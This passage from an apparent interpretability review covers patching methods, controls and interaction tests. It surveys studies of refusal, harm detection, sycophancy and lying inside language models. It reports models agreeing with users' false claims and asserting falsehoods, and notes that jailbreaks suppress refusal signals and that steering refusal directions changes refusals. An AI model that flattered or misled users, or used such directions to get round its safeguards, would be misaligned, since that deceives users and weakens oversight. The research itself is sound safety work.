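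These low rates are reassuring about ordinary patches, but the test can miss nearly all successes that come through the wrong mechanism if neurons stay within their natural range. On models with planted pathways, it detected at most 2.6% of these successes, compared with 80% to 94% when neurons left that range. It also checked only MLP neurons at the last token position, so it could have missed pathways through attention or other positions.

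The results may not carry over to safety behaviour either. Natural runs with the same output are easy to collect when the model chooses between "he" and "she", but a refusal can take many forms and unfold over many tokens. The only check on an instruction-tuned model was small and used grammatical prompts without a chat template. Repeating the planted-pathway experiment with refusal directions would show how much the findings apply to alignment studies.

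### Errors in attribution patching

Localisation can also go wrong before any exact patching, because large searches often use attribution patching to choose which components to test. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error in attribution patching's estimates to later layers. They found that the curvature of the full network's response was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the patched component alone, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based only on the component therefore miss most of the error.

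They propose a reliability score that can be calculated without an exact patch:

reliability score = |second-order term| / |first-order estimate|

If the estimate is 0.5 and the omitted second-order term is 0.4, the score is 0.8. Higher scores mean less reliable estimates. The attention head that attribution patching had ranked 27th instead of 7th scored 1.32, and adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th.

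The score catches most bad estimates but also flags many with smaller errors. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The correction can also fail when the patch is large. On the name-completion task in the same model, applying the correction in one step raised the error from 22% to 47%, while applying it in five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. Even a perfect estimate would only reproduce the result of the exact patch, so it would have the same limits as evidence.

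### Random controls that contain the target

Researchers often test whether a direction is special by comparing it with random ones. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined this control at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They used a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and built it by averaging the differences between paired activations. They scaled every direction to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount.

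They compared three kinds of control: random directions in the whole activation space, random directions within the eight main directions of variation, and directions made by randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. The random reversal is meant to remove the link with sycophancy while keeping everything else about how the direction was made.

| Control | Standard deviation of cosine with the target | Effect at 95th percentile | Controls with a larger effect than the target's 4.23 |
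|---|---|---|---|
| Random in the whole space | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the eight main directions | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Random signs | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Reversing signs did not remove the target direction from the controls. About a quarter of the sign-reversed controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the target, and the four that had larger effects than the target had cosines from 0.80 to 0.93. Across all the sign-reversed controls, those with a higher cosine tended to have a larger effect (rank correlation 0.94).

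For example, suppose two pairs have the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1), with mean (4, 0). Of the four possible sign patterns, one reproduces the mean (cosine 1), one reverses it (cosine −1), and two give vectors perpendicular to it. Adding pairs makes the sign-flipped average shorter, but rescaling restores its strength, so a larger dataset does not necessarily solve the problem. Luo and colleagues found substantial overlap at every layer they examined in two Qwen models.

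The sycophancy direction narrowly missed the study's preset significance threshold against the random-sign controls. This does not show that its effect was unspecific, because those controls contain some of the target direction and are therefore harder to beat. Random directions in the whole space are easier to beat because they are almost perpendicular to the target and tend to have small effects, so many directions unrelated to sycophancy might beat them too. Several of the refusal studies used only this comparison.

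### Controls for a localisation claim

Besides checking the choice of metric, the corrupted prompts and the chat template, researchers who claim to have located a behaviour should:

- Try the same kind of intervention at random locations of equal size, and optimise it as thoroughly there as at the proposed location.
- Patch with natural activations at their natural strength before relying on trained or amplified directions.
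- Compare a single-direction patch with a patch of the whole component, and check whether the effect survives without the part that later layers ignore.
- Hold later neurons within their natural range and measure how much of the effect remains, bearing in mind that this misses unusual combinations.
- Confirm components found by attribution patching with exact patches, and include some that it ranked low.
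- Match control directions by how much they disturb neutral text, and report their cosines with the target.
- Test the intervention on prompts and contexts that played no part in choosing the location, direction or strength.

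## Designs for comparing two mechanisms

The experiments so far try to locate one behaviour at a time. To compare two behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests and admitting ignorance, we also need to know whether they use the same parts of the model and whether one depends on the other. Running the same search for each behaviour answers neither question. Both behaviours could peak at layer 12 but use different attention heads in that layer. They could also have no parts in common but still be linked, if one depends on a signal that the other produces.

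### Overlap between components

Suppose a patching study ranks a model's N attention heads separately for two behaviours and keeps the top K for each. If the rankings are unrelated, each head on one list has a K/N chance of being on the other, so the expected overlap is:

K × (K/N) = K²/N

If two mechanisms' top 20 heads were each drawn at random from 1,024, they would overlap by 0.39 heads on average, so an overlap of five would be very unlikely by chance. For the top 200, the average overlap by chance would be 39 heads.

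This baseline is often too low. If the top heads for both behaviours are all in the last quarter of the network, which has 256 heads, the expected overlap for the top 20 rises to 1.6. Some heads may also carry information to the last token whatever the task, and these would appear on every list. Testing an unrelated control behaviour helps to identify them.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) includes such a control. Kumon and Yanaka patched attention heads and MLPs on seven constructions in which a word such as "who" stands for a missing object later in the sentence, and on eight that permit words such as "any". The control task was to name a capital city's country. In Pythia-1B, the same few heads in layers 7 and 9 mattered across the "who" constructions, but the control showed a different pattern. The "any" constructions had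 no common mechanism, although linguists group them together too.

### Cosine between directions

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero.

But real activations vary mostly along a few directions, and random directions drawn from those few overlap much more. In Luo and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, a cosine of 0.3 would have been unremarkable. A baseline can instead come from the model itself. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measured how closely the direction one neuron writes matches the direction a later component reads, and compared the result with those for 2,000 random components in the same layer.

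Two difference-of-means directions can also look similar just because they use the same comparison prompts. Suppose the mean activations are (1, 0, 0) for behaviour A, (0, 1, 0) for behaviour B and (0, 0, 1) for the comparison prompts. Subtracting the comparison mean gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), whose cosine is 0.5, even though the means for A and B are orthogonal. A fairer baseline than zero is the cosine with a direction for an unrelated topic, computed against the same comparison prompts.

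Overlap and cosine can disagree completely. One head might write (1, 0) for behaviour A and (0, 1) for behaviour B, so the behaviours share a component but not a direction. Or two heads, one for each behaviour, might both write along (1, 0). Interventions distinguish the two cases:

| Intervention | One head, two directions | Two heads, one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one head | Damages both behaviours | Damages one |
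| Remove one direction | Damages one behaviour | Damages both |

Kumon and Yanaka make a related criticism of earlier work on syntax, which compared only residual streams and so might have missed differences in the heads and MLPs that write to them.

### The cross-effect table

To find out whether one behaviour depends on another, researchers can intervene on each mechanism in turn and score every behaviour each time. The table should include an unrelated task to reveal general damage. In this invented example, each number is the share of a behaviour that the intervention destroys:

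| Intervention | Behaviour A | Behaviour B | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable A's components | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Disable B's components | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Disabling A's components destroys most of both behaviours, while disabling B's hardly affects A. This suggests that B depends on A, or at least on something that passes through A's components. If both interventions damaged both behaviours and left the unrelated task intact, shared components would be the more likely explanation.

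The comparison is fair only if the two interventions are about equally strong. The kind of ablation also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) set the outputs of sets of components to zero to test whether each set was necessary for its own task and specific to it. Because zero is an arbitrary value for the model, the study repeated its main experiments with average activations in place of zeros.

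If removing a component damages one family of prompts more than others, that selective effect does not show what the component does. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) screened for attention heads with this effect but did not assign them a role on that basis. Such a head might respond to wording that only that family uses.

### Facts against copying

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an early study of two competing mechanisms, shows why each behaviour needs its own score. It tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the fact (Apple) or copy the false statement (Google), and it favoured the false statement in 96% of 10,000 cases.

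Two heads, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) and L11H10, accounted for about 70% of the total contribution favouring the fact. Both attended to the false answer and lowered its logit instead of raising the true answer's logit. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%.

A head can raise the margin between "Apple" and "Google" by the same amount by promoting "Apple" or by suppressing "Google". Only the separate logits show that these heads favour the factual answer by weakening the copying mechanism. Ortu and colleagues also ablated both heads together, which cut factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. The joint result alone does not show whether the heads' effects are redundant, interdependent or additive.

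*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, similar changes raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, often with the answer inside the product's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". In most other subject areas, the model still favoured the false answer after the change to the two heads.

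### The joint intervention

Let E be the effect of an intervention, always measured from the run with no intervention. The interaction between A and B is:

interaction = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

Zhou's four-cell test used the same formula for early and late layers. Here are two cases in which the effects are recoveries, from patches that restore A, B or both in a corrupted run:

| Mechanism | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
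|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| Either suffices | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

In the first case, a researcher who patches one component at a time sees two negligible effects and discards the whole mechanism. In the second, A and B each seem to account for 90% of the behaviour. Someone who tested only A could report it as the location of the behaviour, and adding the two scores would give an impossible total of 180%.

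Ablation reverses the sign of the interaction. If the model needs both components, ablating either one in the clean run removes 0.9 of the behaviour and ablating both removes 1.0, so the interaction is −0.8. If either component is enough, ablating one removes only 0.1 and ablating both removes 1.0, so the interaction is +0.8. A reported interaction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the direction of patching.

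Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect of even a single patch includes an interaction between the patched component and everything else that differs between the two runs. In GPT-2 small's name-completion task, restoring head L9H9 in the corrupted run raised the margin by 2.58 logits, the largest effect of any head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowered the margin by only 0.29, the 12th-largest effect. The nine heads that help detect the repeated name did almost nothing when restored alone, but all ranked in the top 26 when corrupted.

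Real interactions sometimes fit neither textbook case. In the same task, ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the margin by 4.75 logits, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, an interaction of about −2.5. The other heads helped when the circuit was intact but pushed the model towards the wrong name once the circuit was ablated, so the negative interaction does not mean that the model needs both groups.

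The choice of scale can also create an interaction. Suppose the margin starts at −4, patching A or B alone adds 2, and patching both adds 4. If only two answers are possible, the probability of the right one rises from 0.02 to 0.12 with either patch and to 0.50 with both. The interaction in probability is about +0.28, although neither component affects what the other does. If recovery cannot exceed 1, however, two components that each recover 0.9 must have a negative interaction. Using weaker patches and scoring them by the margin helps to avoid this.

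### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that ablating one attention layer could cause another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. An effect near zero in a cross-effect table may therefore mean either that B does not use A or that something else took A's place.

The best-known case is again name completion in GPT-2 small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three heads that normally copy the name to the output. The margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations. This self-repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*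 (2024) found it in many late heads of Pythia-1B, but ablating those heads still changed the output slightly.

Some self-repair has a simpler explanation than a dormant component switching on after a failure. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in name completion to L10H7 and L11H10, the heads that Ortu and colleagues studied. L10H7 normally suppresses whatever the model is about to predict. When the name-copying heads are removed, the model predicts the name less strongly, so L10H7 suppresses it less, and this reduced suppression looks like repair.

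Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is the general rule. They studied true-or-false questions in four models and changed the main signal gradually instead of deleting it. They describe a later component's contribution to the right answer as:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it takes the value from the opposite answer. The constant γ measures how the component responds to the signal. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 normally, +1 when the signal is absent and +4 when it is reversed. The component appears to compensate for the absent or reversed signal, but γ is the same in all three cases.

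Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the effects of intermediate doses fairly well. The proportions may not hold elsewhere in the models, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. But the argument fits Gong and colleagues' finding that removing more of the original heads increased the backups' contribution.

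Some results look like self-repair even though no component responds to the ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that this can happen when several components add to the margin. For example, suppose two components contribute x and y to a margin of x + y − 2. Both contributions are 3 on the source prompt and 0.5 on the target prompt, so the margins are 4 and −1. Copying either contribution into the target run raises its margin to 1.5 and flips the answer. Setting either contribution to zero gives a margin of 1 on the source prompt and −1.5 on the target prompt, so neither answer changes. Each component looks decisive when patched but dispensable when ablated because patching measures the difference in its contribution between two prompts, while ablation measures the level of its contribution on one.

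### Repeating a patch under different conditions

Conditional patching applies the same patch several times while something else changes, such as the state of another component or the wording of the prompt. If the changing condition is whether B has also been altered, the difference between the two results is the interaction:

[E(A and B) − E(B)] − E(A)

The first bracket is A's effect after the change to B, and the last term is A's effect without that change.

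Gong and colleagues used this to search for backup heads. They ablated each candidate head with the three name-copying heads present and again with them removed, then ranked the candidates by how much the effect of ablating them grew. This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The score fell to about 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker because, although the ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, the average correlation was only 0.12.

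A model may have no backup for a given mechanism. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found circuits for the concept of animacy in four models, removed them, and searched again with the same method. It found no strong compact replacement, though it notes that the method could miss a backup spread over many connections.

Dotsinski and colleagues' experiments with prompts show how much a condition can matter. They made the same change to L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small and varied the opening word or the format:

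| Prompt | Factual answers before | Factual answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Redefine" | 5% | 46% |
| Opens with "Validate" | 6% | 50% |
| Opens with "Review" | 2% | 31% |
| Opens with "Redefine", ends with a question | 50% | 94% |

The percentages count only prompts on which the model gave one of the two expected answers. In the question format, the model gave neither answer on nearly a third of the prompts after the change. Factual answers rose only from 50% to 64% of all prompts in that format. The change reduced copying much more than it increased factual recall.

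### Readable separately, effective together

Components can interact strongly even if a simple probe can read each one. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo-2 models represent instructions such as "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly". They saved the residual stream at the instruction's last token and copied it into a run that contained the question but had a filler token in place of the instruction. They then measured the change in the right answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the model's top choice, 1/2 for its second and so on.

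A linear probe identified the model's task with over 98% accuracy from these states, which the paper calls instruction vectors. But copying the states from two layers together often raised the score by much more than the sum of the gains from copying each layer alone. In the 1-billion-parameter base model, copying layers 4 and 8 together raised the score on the flying task by 0.17. No single layer raised it by more than about 0.05, so the interaction, meaning the gain beyond that sum, was at least +0.06.

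The two findings are compatible because the effect of a patch also depends on later layers. Suppose two numbers are both 1 with the instruction and 0 without it, and a later layer multiplies them. A probe can read the task from either number. In a run without the instruction, restoring one number gives 1 × 0 = 0, and restoring both gives 1.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction vectors are superadditive, meaning their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, but this does not hold for every pair. In the 1-billion-parameter DPO model, copying layer 0 raised the score on an antonym task by 0.10 and copying layer 3 raised it by 0.11, but copying both raised it by only 0.07, an interaction of −0.14.

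The positive interactions may also have a simpler explanation. Later tokens attend to the instruction's position at many layers. A patch at layer 4 supplies the right state at that position, but without the instruction's text the model may be unable to develop it further. A second patch at layer 8 would then supply the state that deeper layers need. The combined patches would work better because later tokens use them at different layers, even if no component combines them directly. Blocking attention to that position over particular ranges of layers would test this.

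### The number of combinations

Exact tests of interactions quickly become impractical. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 178 million sets of three. Isolating a three-way interaction also means subtracting the pairwise ones:

E(ABC) − E(AB) − E(AC) − E(BC) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)

With the run that has no intervention, this takes eight conditions. Ten components would take 1,024.

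Greedy search is a partial remedy. It adds whichever component helps most at each step, as Zong and colleagues did with blocks of MLP weights. Choosing ten of 1,024 heads this way takes 10,195 tests, whereas testing every possible set of ten would take more than 10²³. Each step tests a component alongside those already chosen, so the search can show that a second copy of the same signal adds little.

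A greedy forward search can still miss components that work only together. Suppose restoring A or B alone recovers 0.1 and restoring both recovers 1.0, while C and D recover 0.3 each and 0.6 together. A forward search for two components picks C and then D. A backward search, which starts with everything restored and repeatedly drops the component that matters least, would keep A and B. But if two components duplicate each other, a backward search may drop one as unnecessary. Running both searches would find some of the pairs that a forward search misses, but narrowing 1,024 heads to ten with a backward search takes 524,745 tests, about 50 times as many as selecting ten with a forward search.

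Comparing two mechanisms, A and B, that researchers have already identified takes much less compute, because each can count as one unit however many heads it contains. Four conditions are enough: no intervention, A altered, B altered and both altered. Scoring both behaviours and an unrelated task in each condition gives the cross-effect table and the interaction from the same runs. Repeating the test with random sets of heads, matched in size and drawn from the same layers, shows how much interaction to expect from disturbing any two parts of the model.

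## What comparisons of refusal, harm detection, sycophancy and lying found

A model might use one signal to detect that a request is harmful and another to refuse it, or a single signal might do both. Refusal directions usually can't show which, because researchers compute them from harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, so harm and refusal always occur together. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by adding harmful instructions that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

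### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat template adds after the instruction. Removing these markers had made models refuse far fewer harmful instructions, which suggested that something important happens between the two positions.

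Instructions that the model handled wrongly grouped by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by the model's behaviour at the last prompt token. Harmful instructions that the model answered were therefore closer to other harmful instructions at the last instruction token, but closer to harmless instructions it had answered at the last prompt token.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token. They report in their slides that its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, though adding either direction to harmless prompts made the model refuse. The low cosine by itself is weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, because the two directions come from different tokens and a model may encode the same property differently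 at each.

A test they call reply inversion is more informative. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No", so that recognising harm and using a typical refusal word would lead to opposite answers:

| Request | Change to the activations | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | Add harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
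| Make a cake | Add refusal direction | No | No |
| Make a bomb | Subtract harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No |

The last row provides the strongest evidence. If the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful, the model should have kept answering "Certainly". It switched to "No", so the direction seems to promote negative words regardless of what they mean in context. The second row is weaker evidence, because a direction with no effect would also leave the answer at "No".

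A reader commenting on a forum post also called *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may just elicit refusal words directly. A strong push towards "No" could also hide a change in the model's judgement of harm. Asking the model to answer with neutral labels, such as "A" and "B", would avoid this.

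The same post reports that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe prompts.

### Recognising harm and carrying out a refusal

Later studies found similar separations, but the mechanism differed between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model. Refusal depended specifically on harm in only two of four models, and for GPT-OSS the evidence was only a correlation. In a third model, refusal responded to broader moral content, and the result for the fourth was unclear. A model can therefore have a clear harmfulness direction without basing its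 refusals on that direction alone.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) concludes that a multilingual mixture-of-experts model detects harm in its middle layers and produces the refusal in later ones. This would explain how the model can recognise harm in several languages but refuse unevenly across them. The harm signal was weak and peaked at layer 9. The activation change that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm signal at every layer, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The angle is better evidence than the length, because activations tend to grow with depth anyway.

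Some of the harm signal is present before alignment training. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* extracted directions from successive training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and added them to the final Instruct model. Directions from late in pre-training had modest effects of the expected sign, while those from any stage of post-training worked much better. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that a base model's refusal direction hardly worked in its Instruct version.

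*HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and fine-tunes models to couple the two directions. Its abstract reports better safety with no loss of general capability. Coupling is therefore a promising defence, but the result doesn't show that the separation made the original models vulnerable, since other effects of the fine-tuning could have improved safety.

### Where a wrong opinion takes effect

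Similarly, a sycophantic model that agrees with a mistaken user may have failed to detect the mistake, or it may have detected it and agreed anyway.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. Claims of expertise changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, but phrasing the opinion in the first person instead of the third raised it by an average of 13.6 points.

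The researchers used the logit lens to see where the preference changed. This method applies the output matrix to an intermediate state as though it came from the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the user's answer became dominant at about layer 19 of 32.

They also patched states between prompts with and without the opinion. Copying the no-opinion state into the opinion run reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. But they patched layer 32, the last one. A patch there would have worked no matter which layer the sycophancy originated in, so this experiment does not confirm the logit lens result.

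Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, patched a range of layers in the same model. They used 400 questions that the model answered correctly with a probability above 0.8, then added arguments from three other models for one wrong answer. These arguments lowered the right answer's probability by 0.764 on average. Restoring the original state at layers 10 to 12 had no effect. Restoring it recovered 0.289 at layer 14 and 0.668 at layer 16, while any patch from layer 18 onwards recovered 96.8% of the gap.

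Any experiment of this kind would produce the plateau, but the rise suggests that attention brings the other models' claims to the last token between layers 14 and 18. When components were patched separately, attention outputs had measurable effects and MLP outputs did not, which supports this interpretation. The two studies describe sycophancy as arising in late and middle layers respectively, but the locations their evidence points to are only a few layers apart.

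### Conditional patching of social pressure

Kumarappan and Mujoo also varied how many of four models argued for the wrong answer, and whether their arguments appeared in the user's message or as the model's own earlier turns. The table shows how often the model switched to the wrong answer:

| Models arguing for the wrong answer | In the user's message | As the model's own turns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 12.75% | 60.25% |
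| 4 of 4 | 80.25% | 97.50% |

The researchers repeated the patch under these conditions. Restoring the original state helped substantially only when the other models were nearly unanimous if their arguments were in the user's message, but it already helped when a majority agreed if the arguments were in the model's own turns. They conclude that one circuit responds to both kinds of message but has a different threshold for each.

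The conditional patches are weaker evidence for a shared circuit than they appear. A patch can restore the right answer only if pressure has changed it, so its effect must partly follow the pattern in the table. One fixed threshold could also produce that pattern. Suppose the model switches its answer when total pressure exceeds 3.5, and each opposing model adds 1 unit in a user message but 1.3 units in the model's own turns. Three opponents then produce 3 units in a user message and 3.9 in the model's own turns, so they change the answer only in the model's own turns, while four opponents change it in both settings. A better test of whether the circuit is shared would measure, for individual heads, what share of each condition's gap the patch recovers.

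To examine what the pressure changes, Kumarappan and Mujoo also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many learned features, and reset the 100 features most affected by pressure to their usual values. The wrong answer's probability fell by 21.9 percentage points, but the right answer's rose by only 3.5, and most of the rest went to the other two wrong answers. Resetting only the features that had become stronger had almost no effect, so they infer that pressure suppresses normal reasoning instead of activating a sycophancy circuit. The small gain for the right answer suggests that the reset restored little of that reasoning.

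Alignment training does not appear to be the main reason models give in. Across four model families, base models gave in at least as often as their Instruct versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. In Qwen, arguments placed in the model's own turns changed 92.0% of the base model's answers but only 37.9% of the Instruct model's. These comparisons only count answers, so they don't show whether base and Instruct models give in by the same mechanism.

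### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether sycophancy is a single behaviour inside the model. They compared sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and exaggerated praise of the user. Their nine datasets covered arithmetic and simple facts, and they kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion.

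They computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 but 0.07 at layer 25. The cosine rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction's cosine with each agreement direction stayed below 0.2 in every layer. The researchers found the same pattern in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

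A general signal of agreement and a general signal of falsehood would be enough to produce most of the observed divergence, without a mechanism specific to sycophancy. Suppose an activation holds two numbers. The first is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 otherwise, and the second is 0.7 if the answer is false and 0 otherwise. Sycophantic agreement is then (1, 0.7), genuine agreement (1, 0) and correct disagreement (0, 0). Subtracting the average of the other two cases from each kind of agreement gives (0.5, 0.7) for sycophantic agreement and (0.5, −0.35) for genuine agreement. The cosine between them is 0.01. In an early layer that does not yet distinguish false answers, the second number is always 0 and the cosine is 1.

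Vennemeyer and colleagues next steered each behaviour and measured its effect on the other two. These are average changes across layers, in percentage points:

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
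| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The small cross-effects between the two kinds of agreement are partly a result of the starting rates. Before steering, sycophantic agreement was near 0% and genuine agreement was near 50%, its maximum, because half the users' claims were true. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. Even if one mechanism controlled both, strengthening it would raise only sycophantic agreement, since genuine agreement was already near its maximum. Weakening it would lower only genuine agreement, since sycophantic agreement was already near zero. Both tests would therefore look selective.

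A harder test avoids part of this problem. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers before steering, so sycophantic agreement could rise or fall. Steering sycophantic agreement changed it 4.5 times as much as it changed any other behaviour. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9. In multi-turn conversations, steering with the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. The two directions increased the number of reversals by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10). The behaviours therefore seem partly separable. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* had less success with a similar distinction.

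The evidence that praise is separate from both kinds of agreement is stronger. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to the directions for agreement, and steering praise in the Qwen models barely affected either kind. Training a model to correct its users might therefore leave its flattery unchanged.

### Shared heads for sycophancy and false statements

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared attention heads instead of directions, in twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, a user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks the model whether it is correct. In the second task, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. Pandey calls this "factual lying", although the prompt contains no instruction to lie. In a third task, instructed lying, the model is instructed to assert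 a falsehood.

Pandey scored each head by how much its output differed between the two conditions of a task:

score = ‖W(v⁺ − v⁻)‖

Here v⁺ and v⁻ are the head's average outputs at the last prompt token, and W is the matrix that writes them to the residual stream. Pandey kept the top √N of a model's N heads for each task, so that chance would produce an overlap of about one head. The median overlap between sycophancy and factual lying was 67%, and these four models show the range:

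| Model | Heads kept per task | Heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 21 (66%) |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72 | 57 (79%) |

The overlap remained significant against a baseline that shuffled heads only within their own layers, so depth alone does not explain it. It also depended on whether the task required judging correctness. In Gemma-2-2B, another factual task that required this judgement still shared 13 heads with sycophancy, but a version that did not require it shared only 5.

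However, both main tasks compare prompts that contain a wrong answer with prompts that contain a right one. A head that responds to falsehood would rank highly on both lists whether or not the model then agreed with the user. The overlap is good evidence for a shared falsehood signal but weaker evidence that agreeing with a user and lying share a mechanism.

The score also measures only how much a head's output changes, so Pandey patched individual heads in three smaller models. The two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

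Path patching gave the closest match between sycophancy and lying. Across 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B, the effects for sycophancy and factual lying had a correlation of 0.993. When instructed lying was included, the correlations ranged from 0.973 to 0.996 across 216 connections in Gemma-2-2B, and from 0.988 to 0.995 in Phi-4.

A few large effects can dominate a correlation of this kind. If five of 275 connections had effects of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 in one task and 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8 in the other, and the rest had no effect in either, the correlation would be 0.96 even though the five rank in opposite orders. Pandey's results may follow a similar pattern, since connections from shared heads in Phi-4 restored 90% to 102% of the gap and other connections restored almost none of it. The tasks clearly use many of the same important connections, but the correlation is weaker evidence that they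 use them in similar ways.

### Silencing the shared heads

When Pandey set the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions only went from 69% to 70%. The heads changed the answer margin by 3.91 logits, compared with 0.61 for randomly chosen heads with equally large output weights. Pandey concludes that the circuit controls deference to the user rather than knowledge.

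Disabling the circuit damaged only one of the two tasks that share it, which is odd. Perhaps other heads compensate on true-or-false questions. Or the heads may respond to falsehood in both tasks, while the model relies on them only when answering a user. The rise in agreement could also come from a general tendency to say yes, in which case the model would also agree more often with users who are right.

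The effect did not generalise simply. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the shared heads reduced sycophancy from 100% to 39%. The model's factual accuracy was 50% both before and after, the level expected from guessing, so that test could not have detected any loss of knowledge.

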